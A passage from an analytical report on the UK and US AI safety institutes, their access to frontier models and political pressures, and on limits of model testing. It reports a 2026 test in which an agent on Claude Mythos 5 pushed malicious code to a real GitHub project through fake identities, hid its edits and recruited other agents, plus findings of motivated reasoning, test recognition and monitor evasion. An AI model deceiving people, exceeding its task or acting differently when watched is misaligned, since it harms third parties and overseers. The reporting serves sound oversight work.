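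After its agreement with Anthropic, Britain signed similar memoranda with OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. None of the three is legally binding. Each has research terms, which cover AISI's work with the company on the capabilities and risks of its models, and growth terms, which cover the rest of government and the economy, including the use of AI in public services and, in OpenAI's case, investment in data centres. Google DeepMind's commitments include tools for British scientists and an automated laboratory.

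The memoranda therefore make AISI's research access and the investment the government hopes for part of the same relationship with each company. This could weaken or strengthen AISI's bargaining position, and the terms do not show which effect is greater.

### A test that reached real people

AISI has continued to publish results that developers would not have chosen to advertise. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. This is good evidence that AISI does not simply reassure people. However, a finding about every company is easier to publish than a finding about one, because it does not put any company at a disadvantage to its rivals. An incident in July 2026 was a harder test of AISI's independence, since nearly all of the bad behaviour came from a single developer's model.

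AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test meant to compare a new simulated computer network with an existing one. AISI had AI agents attempt a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs using seven models. It deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

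One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and materials it left behind.

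AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the test, in ten runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

AISI published this on 4 August, a week after the alarm, and named both companies. It also criticised itself for routinely allowing internet access and not reconsidering this quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the agents live, so the behaviour went unnoticed for three days. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside the task, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

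Outside experts disagreed about how well AISI had done. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, thought AISI should have had monitoring in place but called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the disclosure. AISI said it planned to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. It declined Scientific American's interview requests.

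The August report is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The malicious code was on a public website, a maintainer had argued with the agent about it, and AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what the agent had left. An attempt to hide the incident would probably have failed and caused a much worse scandal, so even a timid institute might have published the report.

AISI's next step is more revealing, because nothing obliged it to examine the developer's model so closely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had supposedly done so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The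 Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

The model's written reasoning often contained bad arguments that the targets were simulated. If the model had merely been confused, its reasoning should sometimes have contained bad arguments that simulated targets were real, but it never did. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" because the errors always allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, so the problem was not limited to Anthropic.

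Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, 23 October, acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic replayed the episode from a particular point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's bad reasoning made the attack look justified.

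In both accounts, Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have recognised the test. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test. If they behaved better because they recognised the test, customers can't count on the same behaviour in real use. An institute anxious to please Anthropic could have credited the training without mentioning this possibility.

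Commercial pressure therefore explains very little about this episode. AISI's failures came from its own testing habits, and it published findings that were bad for a company it relied on for access. The relationship seems to have survived, since Anthropic said in August that it was "grateful to the UK AISI for their leadership on this incident" (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*).

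### The models that Britain could not test

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a restricted model for approved partners, without letting AISI test it first, though similar American organisations did get access. The Financial Times was the first to report this. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. If Politico's report of April 2024 was right, that can't be true. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Even this is doubtful for the period before AISI had regular access.

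Anthropic did not explain its decision. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, partly explained it in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every American developer's models.

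Events in June help explain why Anthropic might have set the limit at the American border. On 12 June it cut off all customers from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, because the US government wanted it to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own employees in the United States. Other companies had reportedly warned officials that people could get round the models' safeguards. Two weeks later the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in his letter of permission that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

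The government lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of June, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July. No publicly known order barred Anthropic from giving AISI the next version in September. But a company that had just spent two weeks negotiating to get its products back would have been cautious about sending a more advanced one abroad. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration, and they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

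Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI's report on the July incident, but there is no evidence that the report led Anthropic to deny AISI access to the model. Anthropic had praised AISI's handling of the incident, and it denied access to every other foreign organisation as well. In the same week, it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5, which suggests that it was withholding its newest model from foreign organisations in general.

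On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

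This seems to conflict with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra weeks before. Both accounts could be true if the Americans had finished with Astra in time for the British to test it before release. In that case the policy would set an order of access rather than ban it. The order still matters for AISI because, as eWeek points out, developers can change a model's safeguards most easily before launch, and an institute that has to wait may not get access until after launch.

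In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He named only a Google model, while the reported request had concerned Anthropic and OpenAI, so the announcement did not settle whether the dispute was over, although many people took it to mean that it was. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Indian Express reported that Narayan was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models because of the conversations Britain had held. He also warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

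US policy explains the September request well, since an American official openly stated the policy. It is also the best explanation for Mythos 5.1, though this is less certain because Anthropic has not given its reasons. Commercial interest probably mattered too, though not in the way AISI's critics usually describe. Anthropic's business depended on the US government's permission, which gave it a reason to put American officials' wishes ahead of British ones. AISI needs the developer's consent, and the developer may need to keep its own government content, so British officials can work hard to maintain good relations with a company and still lose access through a decision that the company did not initiate.

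British ministers said little in public at the time. When the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked about the withheld model in Parliament, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer. The Cabinet Office's statement, in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, praised AISI's close work with Anthropic and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. Neither the reply nor the statement criticised Anthropic or the White House. Some of this restraint was surely diplomacy, and Narayan's account suggests that private talks achieved something. Other developers would still have learned that keeping a model from AISI draws little public criticism from British ministers.

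By November the government was more willing to publicize AISI's warnings. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the risks. AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government that cared only about AI investment would not have asked for that letter to be published. But a general warning about the industry is easier for AISI to issue than a finding against one company, and what Burnham asked of the companies remained voluntary.

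### Staff, secrets and conflicts of interest

AISI hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving had worked at both, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Such hires are likely to share their former employers' outlook on some questions. AISI still named OpenAI's model in the July incident and reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had behaved in similar ways.

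Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, and the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) said she would split her time between Downing Street and AISI. The appointment gives AISI a direct route to the prime minister when a test turns up something alarming. It also makes one of AISI's most senior people partly responsible for realising the benefits of AI and supporting economic growth. This tension comes from British policy and a shortage of people in government who understand the technology, rather than from any company.

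The best-documented conflict of interest involves another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Its chair was Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. According to the science minister's letter on the case (McDonald, 2026), they agreed in August that he could stay on as chair if he took no part in decisions that might benefit the company. The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether any conflict would be too serious for the government to manage in this way. Clifford resigned on 6 September, with a two-month handover during which ARIA was not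 to agree any partnerships with Anthropic.

Officials had followed the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and judged the arrangement workable, but it ended four days after it became public. The case is not direct evidence about AISI's staff, but it shows how much a British department was prepared to accept from someone with ties to both government and an AI company. Such connections also have limits. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing one day before Clifford's move there became public, so knowing someone at the company had not been enough to get AISI the model.

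AISI is part of a government department, and its employees are subject to general civil service rules, under which officials may need approval before taking a job outside government. These rules address the risk that individuals might favour a future employer, but not the problem Irving described, which is that the institute as a whole needs to stay on good terms with a developer.

Confidentiality terms could matter more than anyone's career. AISI has cited intellectual property as a reason for not publishing, which implies that it owes developers some secrecy. Agreements to protect trade secrets are normal in any kind of product testing, but an agreement that let a developer delay or block an unfavourable report would be far more serious. It is unclear whether any developer has that right.

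## What does the American centre's record show?

Between April and July 2026 the American centre lost two directors and most of its freedom to publish, and the reporting on these events points to the White House far more than to any AI company. That doesn't fit a simple account of developers winning over the institute, so it helps to ask who wanted each change and who gained from it. A developer can pressure the centre directly, for example by making access depend on a gentle report. Politicians can pressure it because of secrecy, a feud with one company or a struggle over who runs AI policy, or because they want to help the industry, whether or not anyone in the industry asked. Any of these pressures could keep a critical report from the public. A law that let the centre test every model would stop developers from withholding access, but it wouldn't protect the centre from a president who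 disliked its findings.

### What the companies agreed to

In February 2024, three months after the government announced the institute, the Commerce Department formed a consortium around it to help develop guidelines and testing methods. Its more than 200 members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as many other companies, universities and nonprofits. This gave developers an early say in what the institute would measure. Such agenda-setting was the kind of influence that Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned most. But membership doesn't show that any company changed a test, and the new institute had few staff and needed outside expertise.

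The institute announced its first agreements to test models, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the centre has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set out those priorities in June 2025, when he removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes him complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Lutnick was openly acting in the industry's favour. This would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture only if companies had sought the change, and his statement provides no evidence that they did.

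The centre's work seems to have changed less than the language used to describe it. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to make the centre permanent by law, said at a hearing in January 2026 that it had kept many of the same functions under both presidents. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said he wanted the centre to concentrate on technical standards, because good standards would help AI spread across many industries. The British government had a similar hope that AISI would drive uptake of AI. The renaming in autumn 2026 was more cosmetic, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term.

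Lutnick also made the centre what NIST calls "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. Companies benefit from having one office to deal with, and the centre may hear about new models earlier. But the same few people have to both help the companies and judge their products.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. According to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026), the team that helped secure them included Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He helped the government get more access to companies' models, so a background in technology investment doesn't settle whose side an official will take.

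NIST described the agreements in general terms. They let the government evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce. The centre's findings are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can hear the findings and leave the model unchanged.

NIST did not disclose how long before a release the centre gets a model, whether a developer can refuse a particular test, or who decides what the centre may publish. The last point matters most for the worry about access. If a developer can block a report, a bad result can stay hidden even if the centre's staff aren't afraid of losing access. If the government alone decides, a developer can only use informal pressure to keep a result hidden. The announcement fits either arrangement.

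The centre soon took even the announcement off the web. White House officials had told it to do so while they finished an executive order on AI testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

The administration later kept its wider testing rules secret too. It finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.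 Hiding test questions makes sense, because a developer could train a model on the answers. It is harder to justify hiding who runs the tests, when they take place and what happens after a bad result.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

NIST counted more than 40 evaluations but did not name the models or give any results. The count shows that the centre was busy and that developers were giving it models, but not whether it found serious flaws or whether anyone fixed them.

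Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute, but none discovered by the American centre. The American centre, which has less than a third of the British institute's staff, may have found fewer. It may also have reported its findings in classified settings, or the companies may have chosen not to mention them. The comparison reflects poorly on the centre, but it is weak evidence that the centre was lenient with any company.

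The assessments that the centre did publish raise a different problem, because the four cited here all concern Chinese models. Budd (2026), a letter from a Republican senator to two White House officials, cites a September 2025 report on DeepSeek and a May 2026 report on the company's V4 Pro model. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* adds an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In July 2026 the centre and AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The detailed public report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, under the previous administration.

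The centre could have run the same tests on American and Chinese models and still have given readers a lopsided picture by publishing only some of the results. Suppose it tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds a serious flaw in six of each, and publishes only the Chinese results. Every report would be accurate, but readers would learn of six flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones. AISI had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested by December 2025, so weak safeguards are not unique to Chinese models, though some are surely much weaker than others. NDTV notes that the centre has revealed little about how it evaluates language models, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it tried equally hard with both groups.

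The centre also asks different questions about Chinese models. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. This is reasonable to study in models from a country that censors its press, but it means the centre looks for a political failing in Chinese models under an instruction written specifically for them.

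So the centre has not treated the two countries' models alike in its published reports. The reason is less clear, because several explanations fit the same pattern. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, so the centre can test those models without asking permission and has no access to lose by criticising them. An institute would publish the same set of reports if it depended heavily on American developers' goodwill, if its political masters saw China as the main rival, or if it wanted to help American companies against cheaper competitors. The centre also needs no permission to test American models with downloadable weights, so its treatment of those models would help to separate these explanations. If it published equally critical reports on them, dependence on access would look like the better explanation.

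Commercial and political motives are hard to separate on China. In July 2026, as officials debated whether to restrict Chinese models, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, argued that the campaign for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he called them a "duopoly" trying to get rid of open-source competition. A critical report on Kimi K3 could help that campaign even if the testers never considered any company's market share.

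But the centre has not simply served the campaign against Chinese AI. In Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party complains that the centre had reportedly dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest assessments of Chinese models. The Action Plan had called for such findings, and American developers would have welcomed their publication. Secrecy or disorder inside the administration explains the omission better than commercial interest does.

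### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out on Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). One of the newspaper's sources said that officials objected to his time at Anthropic and that some senior people at the White House had not known about the appointment beforehand. Mitchell reports that the Commerce Department said it decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still being onboarded.

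Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who ran the Pentagon, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The Slashdot summary also cites Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who posted online that Burns had given up valuable shares in Anthropic and moved for the job. Ball thought it was obvious that Burns was removed because of his link to the company.

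A feud with Anthropic explains Burns's removal much better than a rule about conflicts of interest. It is reasonable to worry about such an appointment, because the head of a testing body would have to judge a former employer's models, and giving up stock doesn't remove old friendships or habits of thought. But that worry would apply to Burns's years at OpenAI too, and the reported objections concerned only Anthropic. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and he kept his job. Officials could also have asked Burns to stay out of decisions about Anthropic.

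This pressure could distort the centre's work in a way theories of capture don't usually describe. A successor who has watched the White House remove someone for a link to Anthropic has a reason to avoid looking friendly to Anthropic. He might judge that company's models a little too harshly and be a little too easy on those of companies the White House favours. An institute with no commercial ties could still have this bias.

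The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall had spent his career in government and universities, so the same complaint did not apply to him. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 20 July that he had resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The administration did not explain why Fall left. Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House had forced out both men, but the case is far weaker for Fall than for Burns. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre still had no permanent director.

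### How the White House stopped the reports

Officials had the May announcement taken down while they were finishing an executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In it, he asked developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, the job of designing a classified testing process. Some officials complained that a new group would do what the centre was already doing.

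A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Cairncross's office later asked American developers to keep new models from the British institute. The centre continued testing and coordinating with other agencies inside the government. Publication did not stop completely, as the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July.

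Some secrecy made sense, because models had become good enough at hacking that a detailed account of what they could break into might help an attacker. But the centre could have left out the dangerous details and published the rest. Budd, a senator from the president's own party, suggested roughly that in his letter of 26 June. He supported the administration's security aims and asked it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, when Khanna wrote to Lutnick, but Budd's letter came seven weeks earlier.

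Rivalry inside the administration probably also mattered. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Sacks had warned that overzealous testing by anybody could slow new products. His argument would have helped companies, but the reporting attributes the halt to the officials who wanted tighter security.

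The halt spared American developers the embarrassment of critical reports, but the best-documented company lobbying in June supported the centre. OpenAI talked with officials about preserving the centre's power and published a policy blueprint that called for giving it more money and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, said the centre could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies.

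OpenAI may well have made its reported requests to strengthen the centre because it thought better government testing was good for the public, but it also had commercial reasons. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that security agencies might judge a model risky and slow its release. A company could therefore easily prefer civilian testers whom it knew and who had no power to stop a launch. A favourable result from a respected government body is also more useful to a developer than one from a little-known office. Money from Congress would at least not make the centre financially dependent on OpenAI. The warning sign would be a company that supported a larger budget but opposed publication or a right to demand models, and OpenAI's reported requests don't show its position on either.

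### Decisions made without the testers

The restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June showed how little the centre's results could matter. Fortune (2026) traces the restrictions to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, whose team had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Lutnick had made the centre industry's main contact for such problems, but White House officials encouraged Jassy to take the flaw to Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent about it and said the hacking abilities of other developers' models also worried him.

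The centre appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for terms that suited the industry better.

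Company influence is easier to see in this episode than in anything the centre published, but it went from executives to senior politicians and bypassed the testers. The industry as a whole did not get its way, since Jassy's call contributed to a decision that hurt Anthropic. He may only have been reporting a dangerous flaw. Still, a centre that resisted all pressure would not have changed much, because the decision-makers were listening to someone outside it.

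The pattern continued in July, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. NDTV reported that the Commerce Department participated but the centre did not. But Transformer reported that the centre would have a "crucial" part in the voluntary testing standards then under discussion, so it had not lost its role altogether.

### Moving closer to the president

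By October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, adds that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. That was around April, the month in which Burns arrived and left. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to AI decision-makers.

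In November the Associated Press gave a looser account of the arrangement. Two former officials told it that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that findings might be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

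Reporting to the White House could make the centre more prominent. In June the centre had the technical knowledge but other people had the president's attention, and testers who worked near Kratsios might at least be asked for their results before the next such decision. It is less certain that the move would bring more money, because Congress sets the centre's budget and had left it flat for three years. A president who wanted a larger centre could ask Congress for one, and Congress would probably consider the request, but staff don't need to report to the White House for that.

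The critics quoted by the Associated Press give no example of a finding that anyone changed. They are worried about the structure, which does make it easier for politicians to favour companies without leaving much trace. When an independent agency publishes a report and the White House disagrees, the public can see both positions. If the testers answer informally to the White House, an adviser who wants to protect a product launch can ask for another month of checking in an unrecorded conversation. Because most of the centre's reports are unpublished, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare with the one officials finally used.

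Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security that required secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. AISI's remit narrowed in a similar way in 2025. In the American case, too, the narrower focus suits developers who would rather not discuss those risks, although security officials had their own reasons for it.

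The arrangement also makes the centre dependent on particular officials. Later in November Trump replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, also a Wall Street Journal report, a person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. Davies could let the centre publish again or keep its findings secret, so a developer that wanted either outcome would now have a reason to make its case to her office instead of to the testers.

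## Why can a model pass its tests and still do harm in use?

Even if developers gave an institute everything it asked for, no politician interfered, and the institute published all its results, its reports could still mislead readers about how much harm a model will do. This is because a test on a model leaves out the people who will use it.

Much of the harm from AI arises from how people and organisations use it, and tests of a model leave out most of that use. The same model can also be harmless in one setting and ruinous in another, because settings differ so much. A pass is therefore a poor guide to the harm a model will do in use. The steps in this argument hold up fairly well, but the conclusion is much stronger for some kinds of harm than for others.

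### Harm that comes from use

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of such an email may be harmless, saying only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model isn't given when it writes the email, so a developer could be sure of preventing phishing emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a question about safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

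Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, also notes that a request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. He proposes that developers verify users' credentials before a model answers questions on subjects such as advanced virology. This would put the safeguard in the product around the model, where information about the user is available.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than their title suggests. They write mainly about misuse, from cyberattacks to cheating on homework, and think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. They also think it makes sense to study models when people might rely on bad legal or medical advice.

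The argument about missing context has lost some force since 2024, when most people used models through a chat window. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has plenty of evidence about what its user is doing. But a careful criminal can still divide the job among several accounts or models so that none has the full context.

Harm can also occur when nobody intends any. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) points out that models now answer emails, trade stocks and control physical systems, and warns that there is no way to prevent them from causing incidental harm during harmless tasks. Besides the setting, the choice of model can matter a great deal. In AISI's cyber test of July 2026, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although both had open internet access.

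### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Engineers in other industries faced this problem long before language models existed. In the branch of engineering called system safety, they try to find and control the conditions that lead to accidents, including conditions in management, training and law. The "system" therefore includes the people and organisations around an AI product as well as the product itself.

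Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes the loss of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The assistant boatswain, who was supposed to close them, was asleep in his cabin. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he assumed they were closed. The car deck had no dividing walls, so that vehicles could drive on and off easily. Water flooded the deck and ran to one side as the ship turned, and the ferry capsized, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived safely.

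Nothing in this account suggests that the doors were faulty, so testing them would not have saved anyone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and quotes her definition of a hazard as a state that will lead to an accident when it coincides with the worst conditions around it. The hazard here was open doors at sea. Surrounding conditions such as the ship's speed and the shallow water help explain why the same hazard was harmless on one voyage and fatal on another.

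Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives an AI example of each half. Weather models make wrong forecasts, but flying remains safe because airlines can update the forecasts with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Facial recognition can be extremely accurate and still do grave harm if its users want to single out a minority.

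Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology had made a stronger claim just after the Bletchley Park summit. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he wrote that more reliable software is not necessarily safer and that a "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron. He also called such models "unsafe-by-design" and opposed certifying them.

The history of accidents supports Dobbe's point about reliability, but neither that history nor his own theory supports "unsafe-by-design". If safety belongs only to a whole arrangement of machines, people and rules, then a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. His better argument, in the same article, is that software becomes dangerous when nobody understands what it should and should not do. Nobody can write a complete specification for a model that people use for almost anything, so no tester can check the model against one.

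### What a test on a model leaves out

*Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applies this reasoning to AISI. The institute's researchers had spoken to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations. The paper gives three reasons why evaluations cannot determine whether a model, or a product that uses it, is safe in real conditions. First, companies can game the tests by training a model on the test questions or choosing tests that suit the model. Second, small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. Third, safety depends on how people use a model, and testers know less about how a general-purpose model will be used than they would about a cancer drug or a car engine.

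An institute can limit gaming by keeping its tests secret, as AISI does, and it could deal with changing versions by testing each new one if developers allowed it. But better tests of the same kind would not show how people will use the model, which is why the Ada Lovelace Institute considers this the most fundamental reason. That institute's evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what specialists think is wrong with evaluations, not how often a good result is misleading.

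According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), existing evaluations largely test a model's responses to isolated prompts, without considering the interface or how people interact with the product. This is less true of AISI than of the field as a whole. In AISI's founding document, the UK government wrote that governments need "technical and sociotechnical expertise", where sociotechnical means concerning technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. AISI's uplift studies have real people use a model, but for dangerous tasks. Since its remit narrowed in 2025, AISI has had little reason to examine what happens when a model is used in a school or a benefits office.

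Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* why capable engineers leave so much out. Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a black box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. Most software depends on this practice, called abstraction, but it causes trouble when the quality people care about belongs to the whole process and not just to the program. Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap.

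In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant see a software estimate of whether that person will fail to appear for a hearing. Suppose the software passes a fairness test because it recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two ethnic groups. Judges follow 95% of these recommendations for one group and 75% for the other, and never release anyone without such a recommendation. The courts then release 57% of the first group and 45% of the second.

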